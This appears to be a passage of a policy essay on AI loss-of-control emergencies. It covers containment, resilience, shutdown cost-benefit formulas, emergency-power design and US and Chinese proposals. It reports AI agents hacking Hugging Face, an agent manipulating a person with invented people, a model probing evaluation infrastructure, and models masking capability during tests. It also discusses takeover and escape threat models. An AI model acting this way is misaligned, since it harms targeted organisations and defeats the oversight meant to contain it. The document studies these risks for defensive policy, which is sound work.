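- **Affordances:** the resources through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access or a bank account. Developers should leave out any that the task doesn't need.
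- **Permissions:** what the system may do with those resources. An agent that has to read a database shouldn't also be able to delete it.

AISI has adopted much the same approach since July. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test, and they are building narrower network controls.

Competition will push companies to give agents more freedom, because they can often earn more that way. Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger that loss, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger entirely. They recommend keeping limits, monitoring and easy-to-use emergency plans in place for as long as the vulnerability lasts. A sharp jump in capability could create this vulnerability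 overnight if systems that already had wide access received a much stronger model.

### A society that can afford to switch off

Resilience makes incident containment more practical, because an emergency shutdown is only a credible option if people can live with the consequences. Leaders can shut down a country's networks if it can manage without them for a week, but they will hesitate, even when they have good reason to act, if its hospitals can't treat patients without a connection.

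Suppose there is a probability *p* that a system is really out of control. It would do damage *L* if nobody stopped it, and a shutdown that stops it would cost *C*. The shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*

so officials need to be at least *C*/*L* certain that the threat is real. If *L* is $3 trillion and a week without networks costs $300 billion, they need to be 10% certain. If offline records, local food stocks and backup power reduce the cost to $60 billion, 2% is enough. They could act earlier, while the system was still easy to stop.

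Acting earlier also means more false alarms. If officials shut down networks whenever they saw a 2% chance of a real emergency, as many as 49 out of 50 shutdowns could be unnecessary. The public might tolerate a few of these, but then demand that the networks stay on in a real emergency. Better detection is therefore worth funding alongside the stockpiles, because it reduces false alarms without making officials wait.

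Gruetzemacher calls this kind of preparation "resilience to containment measures". His priorities are food, medicines and electricity. Food may be the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. But he says no state has acted on their work, which weakens his argument that resilience is more politically achievable than slowing AI.

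Gruetzemacher also thinks good preparation could deter an adversarial system. A system that expected people to shut down the networks would have less reason to attempt a takeover. This depends on how the system weighs its chances, and he admits that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take a large risk anyway.

Containment can also hinder the response to an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with Anthropic's models, the requests failed because the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* describes how Hugging Face instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers and reconstructed about 17,600 events. Developers could avoid this problem by approving emergency teams for access in advance.

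### Limits that would bind a superintelligence

All of these plans assume that people can still stop the system. Many who fear an AI takeover doubt that anyone could stop a superintelligence, and Christiano warns that shutting it down is harder than it sounds. He thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and weren't trying to take control of everything.

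Several RAND researchers argue that people don't have to be cleverer than a superintelligence to restrain it. Gruetzemacher draws on work by Geist and Moon and by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who look for physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around. For instance, a computer can't calculate without electricity, however good its software is. Engineers could build defences on such limits until the only attacks left had a high risk of failure or discovery.

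Gruetzemacher suggests two defences. Robots could have a hardware check that stops them working unless they regularly receive a coded authorisation from equipment under human control. Power stations could keep physical shut-off switches that nobody can override through a network, and restarting a station would require two people to be present. Such measures could make recovery possible where it otherwise would not be, though it would still be extremely costly.

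The physical limits are more reliable than most of the mathematical ones. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that a message encrypted with a random key at least as long as the message reveals nothing about its content, if nobody reuses or steals the key. This holds however intelligent the attacker is. But almost all practical cryptography depends on problems that mathematicians only believe to be hard. The weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December show that AI can overturn such a belief, so a robot's authorisation code might not restrain a superintelligence.

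Real equipment also falls short of the theory, because a switch may be miswired or an engineer may connect the equipment to a network for convenience. People remain the hardest part to secure, because a system that can't defeat a lock can still try to persuade someone to open it. In AISI's test, an agent tried to get past someone by inventing other people to pressure that person. Suppose a system could persuade any one guard 5% of the time. If two guards have to agree independently, its chance at each site falls to 0.25%. But if it tried at 200 sites and needed to succeed at only one, its chance would be about 39%.

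Gruetzemacher concedes that his examples have limitations. A complete defence would need a list of every condition that keeps recovery possible, and experts would have to keep updating it. He isn't sure which organisation could manage that. A superintelligence could use a route missing from the list, such as an engineered virus, so he also wants governments to regulate dangerous biological equipment.

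Barriers can be valuable even though no set of them will be complete. If a system has to succeed at several risky steps, people have more chances to notice it, and a system only somewhat more capable than people may fail. This argument is much weaker for a system that can find new routes faster than people can close them. Physical barriers therefore make it reasonable to expect that people could recover from some escapes, but that is a poor reason to build a system that would test them.

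### Learning from near misses

A near miss is useful only if people act on it. This is especially important for AI if MIRI is right that the first failure of a superintelligence would be final, because people could then learn only from the failures of weaker systems.

AI organisations missed several early warnings in 2026. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with the outage in July didn't understand how serious this was. On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, AISI reported that during one of its own tests, which was accidentally impossible to solve, a model had tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside and set off a security alert. Four days later, Mythos 5 began its attack on the software project, in a test that still had no live monitoring of the agents.

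Both organisations changed much more after their own incidents. OpenAI paused an important stage of training for its latest models and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It now requires monitoring for every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. AISI is adding live monitoring and checking that its tasks can be solved. Anthropic attributes its models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and has agreed to a METR investigation of at least eight weeks.

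Responses outside these organisations were less consistent. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details and provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins dismissed OpenAI's first announcement as more publicity than apology. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* found few people ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

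People are understandably suspicious when a company describes how powerful its own product is. Independent investigations are a good way to address this, because outsiders can check the company's claims. Wijk and colleagues had access to about 1,300 full transcripts, and their account of the agents' behaviour is in some ways more disturbing than OpenAI's.

The history of pandemics suggests that even a thorough investigation may change little. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which the World Health Organization set up to review the response to Covid-19, counted 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 flu pandemic. They had published 16 reports, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations. Governments can also neglect what they learn from practice emergencies. In 2016 a British exercise called Cygnus showed that the country's plans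 couldn't cope with a severe flu pandemic. Officials still hadn't acted on many of the lessons when Covid-19 arrived.

South Korea did better. After an outbreak of the respiratory disease MERS killed 38 people there in 2015, the government changed the law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. In early 2020 the country was testing for Covid-19 on a large scale while many others were still struggling to begin. It had suffered harm at home, and it could fix a specific fault in the law without waiting for other countries.

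The July incidents did much less harm, so the public has put less pressure on governments to act. But they revealed specific faults, and a regulator could check whether developers have fixed them. It could start by asking every major developer which of its internal tests still run without live monitoring, and who is responsible for stopping those tests.

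## Who should declare an emergency, on what evidence and with what powers

A developer can stop its own tests, but only a government can order a company to shut down a model it wants to keep running. After a sharp jump in capability, officials may have to give such an order before they know how dangerous the model is. Emergency thinking means acting without proof and with fewer checks than usual, because delay could do more harm than a mistake.

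The US government has already improvised an emergency response. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, citing risks to national security. The White House reportedly also pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that the government lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. It cites two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider such "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Because the two sides settled the matter informally, outsiders can't easily tell whether the models were safe all along or the companies fixed a real problem.

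### Thinking before the emergency

The social theorist Elaine Scarry argues in *Thinking in an Emergency* that governments use claims of emergency to get around democratic deliberation. They assume that people can either think or act, and that thinking has to give way when action is urgent. Scarry calls this a false choice. According to Hadfield's (2011) review of the book, she believes that people can deliberate in advance and turn their conclusions into habits, laws and procedures, so that they can act quickly without acting thoughtlessly.

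In an interview with David Johnson of *Boston Review*, Scarry gives the example of emergency surgeons. A surgeon who has mentally rehearsed nine of the ten things an operation requires can concentrate on inventing the tenth.

An AI developer, a cloud provider and a regulator that regularly handle small incidents together may cope better with an AI capability that nobody expected, even if they couldn't have rehearsed for it. Scarry's account of the 1995 earthquake in Kobe, Japan, gives some support for this. Japan had about 300,000 neighbourhood associations, and their members played a large part in the rescue work. They hadn't practised for an earthquake, but they had swept their streets and looked after children and elderly people, so they already knew one another and felt responsible for the area.

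Scarry also defends procedures that slow governments down. The US Constitution requires Congress to authorise a war, and she argues that its framers wanted it to take effort to persuade Congress. Her argument is a good reason to require slow deliberation before a government bombs a foreign data centre, which it can't undo, but a weaker reason to require it before a company pauses one model for a day.

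### Powers that run out

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman worked out how a democracy could act quickly without making emergency powers permanent. He expected more terrorist attacks after those of September 2001, and feared that politicians would respond to each one with new permanent restrictions on liberty.

He proposes what he calls a supermajoritarian escalator, in which an emergency needs more and more votes to continue:

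| Stage of the emergency | Who has to approve it |
|---|---|
| **First week**, or two weeks if the legislature isn't in session | The executive alone |
| **Next two or three months** | A majority of the legislature |
| **Two months after that** | 60% |
| **Another two months** | 70% |
| **Every later renewal** | 80% |

After about six or seven months, 21 members of a 100-seat chamber could end the emergency by voting against it. If renewal needed only a simple majority, a government with a loyal party could renew its powers forever. Ackerman notes that Israel has been under an official state of emergency since its creation, and that a simple majority can renew it without limit.

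Ackerman also draws on the Roman Republic, where the two consuls could appoint a dictator for up to six months. A consul could not appoint himself, so he had little reason to declare an emergency unless it was necessary. Rome appointed about 90 dictators over 300 years, and none broke the time limit. Ackerman doesn't want to copy this system, but its separation of roles could be useful for AI. If independent evaluators declare that a model is dangerous and a government department decides how to respond, neither can create an emergency to increase its own power.

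One objection to setting out emergency powers clearly in law is that officials will use them more often. Ackerman summarizes this objection as "If you build it, they will come". He thinks setting time limits and requiring a larger majority for each extension would reduce this danger, and that improvising after every attack would be worse.

Ackerman's proposal doesn't fit AI perfectly. He assumed that terrorism could cause panic but didn't threaten the survival of Western democracies, whereas some people think AI threatens everyone's survival. The danger may also last longer than any public panic. If thieves copy a model's weights, the copies will still exist after seven months, however the legislature votes. The escalator therefore suits broad powers, such as control over every data centre in a country, better than it suits an order to keep one proven rogue system switched off. If the danger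 lasts, the legislature can use the months of emergency to pass an ordinary law.

### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A shutdown has to avert more expected harm than it costs, but it may come too late to prevent all of the harm. Suppose it costs *C* and averts only a share *e* of a harm *H*. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, the shutdown is worthwhile if

*p* > *C*/(*eH*)

With *C* = $10 billion, *H* = $1 trillion and *e* = 0.5, officials should act if the probability is above 2%. Resilience lowers this threshold by making *C* smaller, and delay raises it by making *e* smaller.

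This assumes that officials must choose immediately, but they can often wait for more evidence. Suppose another day of investigation would show for certain whether the threat is real. If it isn't, waiting saves the $10 billion. If it is, the system will have spread in the meantime and the shutdown will avert less harm. Officials should act today if the expected harm from waiting is greater than the expected saving:

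*p*(*e*₀ − *e*₁)*H* > (1 − *p*)*C*

where *e*₀ is the share of the harm they can avert today and *e*₁ the share they can avert tomorrow. With the same figures as before:

| Share of the harm a shutdown would avert tomorrow | Act today if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 45% | 17% |
| 25% | 4% |
| None | 2% |

Officials can reasonably ask for much better evidence if the harm grows slowly, but if waiting even a day would be too late, they have to act on a 2% chance that the threat is real or accept the risk. A sharp jump in capability therefore justifies hasty action only if it also lets the system do harm quickly. Officials would have more time to investigate a model that suddenly became brilliant at mathematics but had no access to outside computers.

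Even accurate monitoring produces mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare. Suppose monitoring software detects 99% of real emergencies and wrongly flags 1% of harmless incidents. If one incident in 1,000 is a real emergency, about 10 out of 11 alarms will be false. The chance that an alarm is real, about 9%, is still above the 2% threshold, so under the rule every alarm would justify a $10 billion shutdown.

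The formula leaves out how false alarms weaken later responses. Suppose each false alarm leads a fifth of the companies still willing to obey orders to stop obeying them, and *e* falls in proportion. After four false alarms, *e* would drop from 0.5 to about 0.2. Officials would then need to put the chance of a real emergency at about 5% or more for a shutdown to be worthwhile, and a shutdown in a real emergency would avert about $205 billion of harm instead of $500 billion.

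A cheap first step avoids much of this problem. If isolating only the suspected system costs $10 million and averts a tenth of the harm, it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. Officials could therefore do it after every credible alarm and order the national shutdown only if stronger evidence arrives. This also supports Gruetzemacher's recommendation to start with limited measures and escalate, provided the system can't use the first step as a warning.

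### When nobody knows the probability

Someone has to estimate *p*, but Kapoor and Narayanan consider estimates of speculative AI risks too poorly grounded to guide policy. The formula is also easy to abuse. If an official sets *H* at $100 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.02%, and almost any suspicion justifies a $10 billion shutdown.

This is a serious problem for a forecast about the next 20 years, but less so once an incident has begun, because investigators then have some direct evidence, such as records of an agent breaking into another company's computers. Even large disagreements may not change the decision. If one expert puts the probability at 5% and another at 50%, both should support a shutdown that is justified at any probability above 2%. They would disagree about a shutdown that costs $100 billion and is justified only above 20%. Poor estimates are therefore a stronger objection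 to expensive measures than to cheap ones.

Governments can also choose observable events in advance as triggers, such as a model copying itself to computers its developer doesn't control. Officials then only have to establish whether the event has happened. Whoever writes the trigger still has to judge how worrying the event is, but they can do so in public, with time to hear objections and before anyone knows which company the rule will affect.

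One historical case gives some support for taking this time. Kapoor and Narayanan recall in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet, and could have made criminals of chemistry teachers if Congress had passed it in the week of the bombing. The version that eventually passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

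Kapoor and Narayanan give three criteria for an extraordinary intervention: the harm is undemonstrated, the burdens fall on people who aren't responsible, and the intervention bypasses normal government. They add that a precautionary measure is more extraordinary if a less restrictive alternative would work. The three criteria help show which emergency measures need the strongest justification.

An order to stop a system that is already attacking hospitals, issued under a law Congress has passed, has almost none of these features. The restrictions of June 2026 had more of them, because the government acted on anticipated risks and used a law written for another purpose, although the restrictions were short. An indefinite ban on open-weight models, issued by a president alone after one frightening test result, would have all three and would affect thousands of researchers and businesses that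 had done nothing wrong.

Pre-agreed triggers mainly address the concern that emergency powers bypass normal government. A law can make a precautionary measure more accountable, but the harm is still anticipated rather than demonstrated. Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that governments will demand more power with each new technology, until emergency powers become permanent control over what people may build and publish. Expiry dates address that worry better than triggers do.

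### Plans without a clear trigger

As of July 2025, there were no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over AI should lead to an emergency response, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025). Experts didn't agree on which capabilities could cause a loss of control or which warning signs were most reliable. AI companies' safety policies differed on how to escalate a problem. Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, clear escalation procedures and regular exercises.

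The American proposals are older. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and respond to three threats: loss of control, theft of model weights, and users getting around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In its first scenario, a new model speeds up a company's research tenfold. Some employees fear the consequences for national security but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

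Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside the companies and a government unit for AI emergencies. They also want plans for particular scenarios, which may include "red lines" or "triggers" for activating them. The hotline could be especially useful after a sharp jump, because outsiders may not see progress inside a company. It would be cheap to set up, and a mistaken call would do far less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

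China has gone further in fitting AI into its existing emergency system. Its Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases:

1. Prevention and preparedness
2. Monitoring and early warning
3. Response and rescue
4. Recovery and reconstruction

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines for generative AI services, issued in September 2025, apply the four phases to AI, sort incidents into ten categories and define four levels of severity.

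The severity levels give companies and officials a common scale. But Zhang and colleagues say that China's current AI rules deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes is underdeveloped. They recommend that China require frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to particular safeguards if a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have already proposed a similar framework, with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and oversight and "red lines" that can stop further development or release.

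These policies belong mainly to the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare them to fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. A developer would know from its policy when to strengthen its security, but an official would still need a rule for when to cut off the developer's data centre. Capability thresholds also depend on tests, and a model that recognises a test may appear to be below the threshold. Governments therefore also need triggers based on what a system actually does.

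International agreements take longer still. Chatham House, a London research institute, recommends drafting them before a crisis so that governments don't have to start negotiating during one. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators. Because an American-led draft had been ready for years, governments could move quite quickly once they were willing to agree.

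A ready-made AI agreement would need a fixed core that states the main obligations and separate parts that governments could adapt to the crisis. For example, a rule about sharing evidence might be useful after any incident, while controls on laboratory equipment would matter only after a biological one. Chatham House also recommends using existing bodies for enforcement where possible and setting up private channels between governments.

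Domestically, the paper proposes contingency powers that take effect automatically when a pre-defined trigger occurs. Officials could then demand data quickly and impose temporary restrictions, under court supervision. Unlike an automatic shutdown, this leaves a person to decide whether to use the powers.

A draft treaty can't create trust, however, and the Kigali example concerns a danger that grew over decades. If a model escaped, even a perfect draft might not get enough signatures within days. Private channels between governments are likely to help sooner. A government could use them to explain that a large network shutdown was meant to stop a rogue system, not to prepare for an attack.

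### What the American bills would allow

The US government has no permanent law for AI emergencies yet. In September, the heads of several leading companies signed an accord with President Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Members of Congress have since proposed stronger rules, and the proposals differ most in what officials need before they can act.

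The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed emergency procedure. Under the July version, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious harmful conduct without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of a developer or user.

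Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a fourth proposal. Anthropic circulated its own draft in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill then before Congress.

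| Proposal | What officials need before they can act | What they could do | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act**, July version | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce suspends or restricts a model's development, release or internal use | Orders expire after 45 or 90 days |
| **AI Kill Switch Act** | An incident outside testing | Homeland Security orders a slowdown or shutdown | Covers only systems that companies offer to others, above certain costs and revenues |
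| **SAFE AI Act**, discussion draft | For blocking a release, a judgement that the model is unacceptably dangerous | Commerce blocks the release, and can also issue emergency halting orders | Most measures other than halting orders start after 18 months |
| **MONITOR Act** | No emergency, because every advanced model needs approval before release | The government withholds approval | Approval is tied to release |
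| **Anthropic's leaked draft** | Proof to a court of an imminent catastrophic risk | The government blocks the model | A court has to be convinced first |

The FRONTIER Act resembles Ackerman's proposal in some ways. The Secretary could issue a 45-day order on a preliminary finding, and would have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem unless there was no time. A 90-day order would need a full written finding, and each renewal would need a new one. Every order would state the conditions for lifting it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

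But the Secretary could keep renewing an order without a vote in Congress, which would receive only regular reports and copies of the orders. Ackerman relied on legislators to stop emergencies from becoming permanent, while the FRONTIER Act relies more on judges. Relying on judges is reasonable for an order against one model, since a judge can examine the evidence about it. It would be less reassuring if the Secretary used many such orders to control the whole industry.

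The definition doesn't specify how likely the harm must be. If a model has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, and an order would prevent half of that damage, the order is worth at most $50 million. Suspending a model that millions of people use for work could easily cost more. The $1 billion figure therefore works better as a minimum for considering an order than as a sufficient reason to issue one.

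The July version would also make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This could prevent some improvised measures like those of June, and it would give companies more certainty. But officials could lack a power they need if a new danger doesn't fit the definition. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim et al., 2026) reports that the revised version adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, which shows how quickly a list of dangers can need extending.

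Anthropic's draft would give companies more protection from a mistaken or politically motivated order, and the June restrictions show why a company might want that. But requiring officials to go to court first takes time, and the developer would hold most of the evidence. When harm grows quickly, it is safer to let officials impose a short order first and make them defend it in court within days. A mistaken order would cost the company some revenue, but a shutdown may no longer work if a judge needs a week to be convinced that a system is spreading.

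The AI Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have covered the attack on Hugging Face, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents outside structured testing and applies to systems offered to other people. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. This gap could also matter after a sharp jump in capability, because a new capability is likely to appear first in a model that only its developer uses.

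The Kill Switch Act also gives companies up to 15 days to report an incident, much longer than the limits Zhang and colleagues describe elsewhere. California requires a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's code of practice allows two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Even 24 hours could be too long after an escape, so the developer needs authority to shut down its own system without waiting for the government.

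The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills that directly addresses pacing. It would let a government testing body limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If a jump came before then, the government could order a halt but would have few of the evaluators it needed to decide when to end it.

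AP expects any of these bills to face a difficult fight, even though Democrats will control Congress from January, because Trump dislikes anything that could hold back the industry. An emergency power may be more likely to pass than broader regulation. The AI Kill Switch Act has a Republican sponsor, and Hashim and Irwin report in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (2026) that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

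### What to decide in advance and what to leave open

Officials should settle who is in charge before a system starts spreading. Different bills would give emergency powers to the Department of Commerce and to the Department of Homeland Security, and the White House has a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence. If Congress passed more than one of these bills, a company could receive conflicting orders. One named official should be able to order the first measures, with a deputy who can act at any hour. Wasil and colleagues also want clearer responsibilities for each agency.

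The first measures should also be prepared in advance. A developer should know which systems it will isolate, and its cloud provider should know whose instructions to follow. They can then run drills to find out whether isolation takes ten minutes or ten hours. These measures should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, because officials will sometimes use them when nothing is wrong.

Someone also has to decide what happens if the government does not act. The American AI Security Act, another bill from November, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to review a powerful model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline. This protects companies from a slow agency. But reviewers might need longer after a sharp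 jump in capability, and a missed deadline could then put a dangerous model into public use. Letting a court briefly extend the deadline might be safer for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

Compensation is also easier to settle beforehand. Ackerman proposes paying innocent people for the time they spent in emergency detention. A government could likewise compensate hospitals and small businesses for losses from a shutdown that proved unnecessary. Payment would give them less reason to resist the next order, and officials would see more clearly what their mistakes cost.

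Governments should leave longer-lasting decisions open until people know more. A jump in hacking ability might call for a few months of restricted access while companies repair their software. A jump in biological ability might call for much longer controls, and a jump in mathematics for none. A government that committed now to permanently banning open-weight models after any jump could prevent defenders from using the best tools. Governments should also leave open how an emergency will end, except that they should require evidence that the danger has gone and set a date when the powers expire.

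The same caution applies to measures that could themselves do enormous damage, such as shutting down a country's networks or attacking a foreign data centre. Governments can prepare for these measures and agree on who must consent to them, but no predefined trigger should set them off automatically.

Some dangers won't match any trigger. A law could therefore let the executive act without a trigger for a week, but only with measures it can reverse. To continue after that, the executive would have to explain the danger to the legislature and win a vote.
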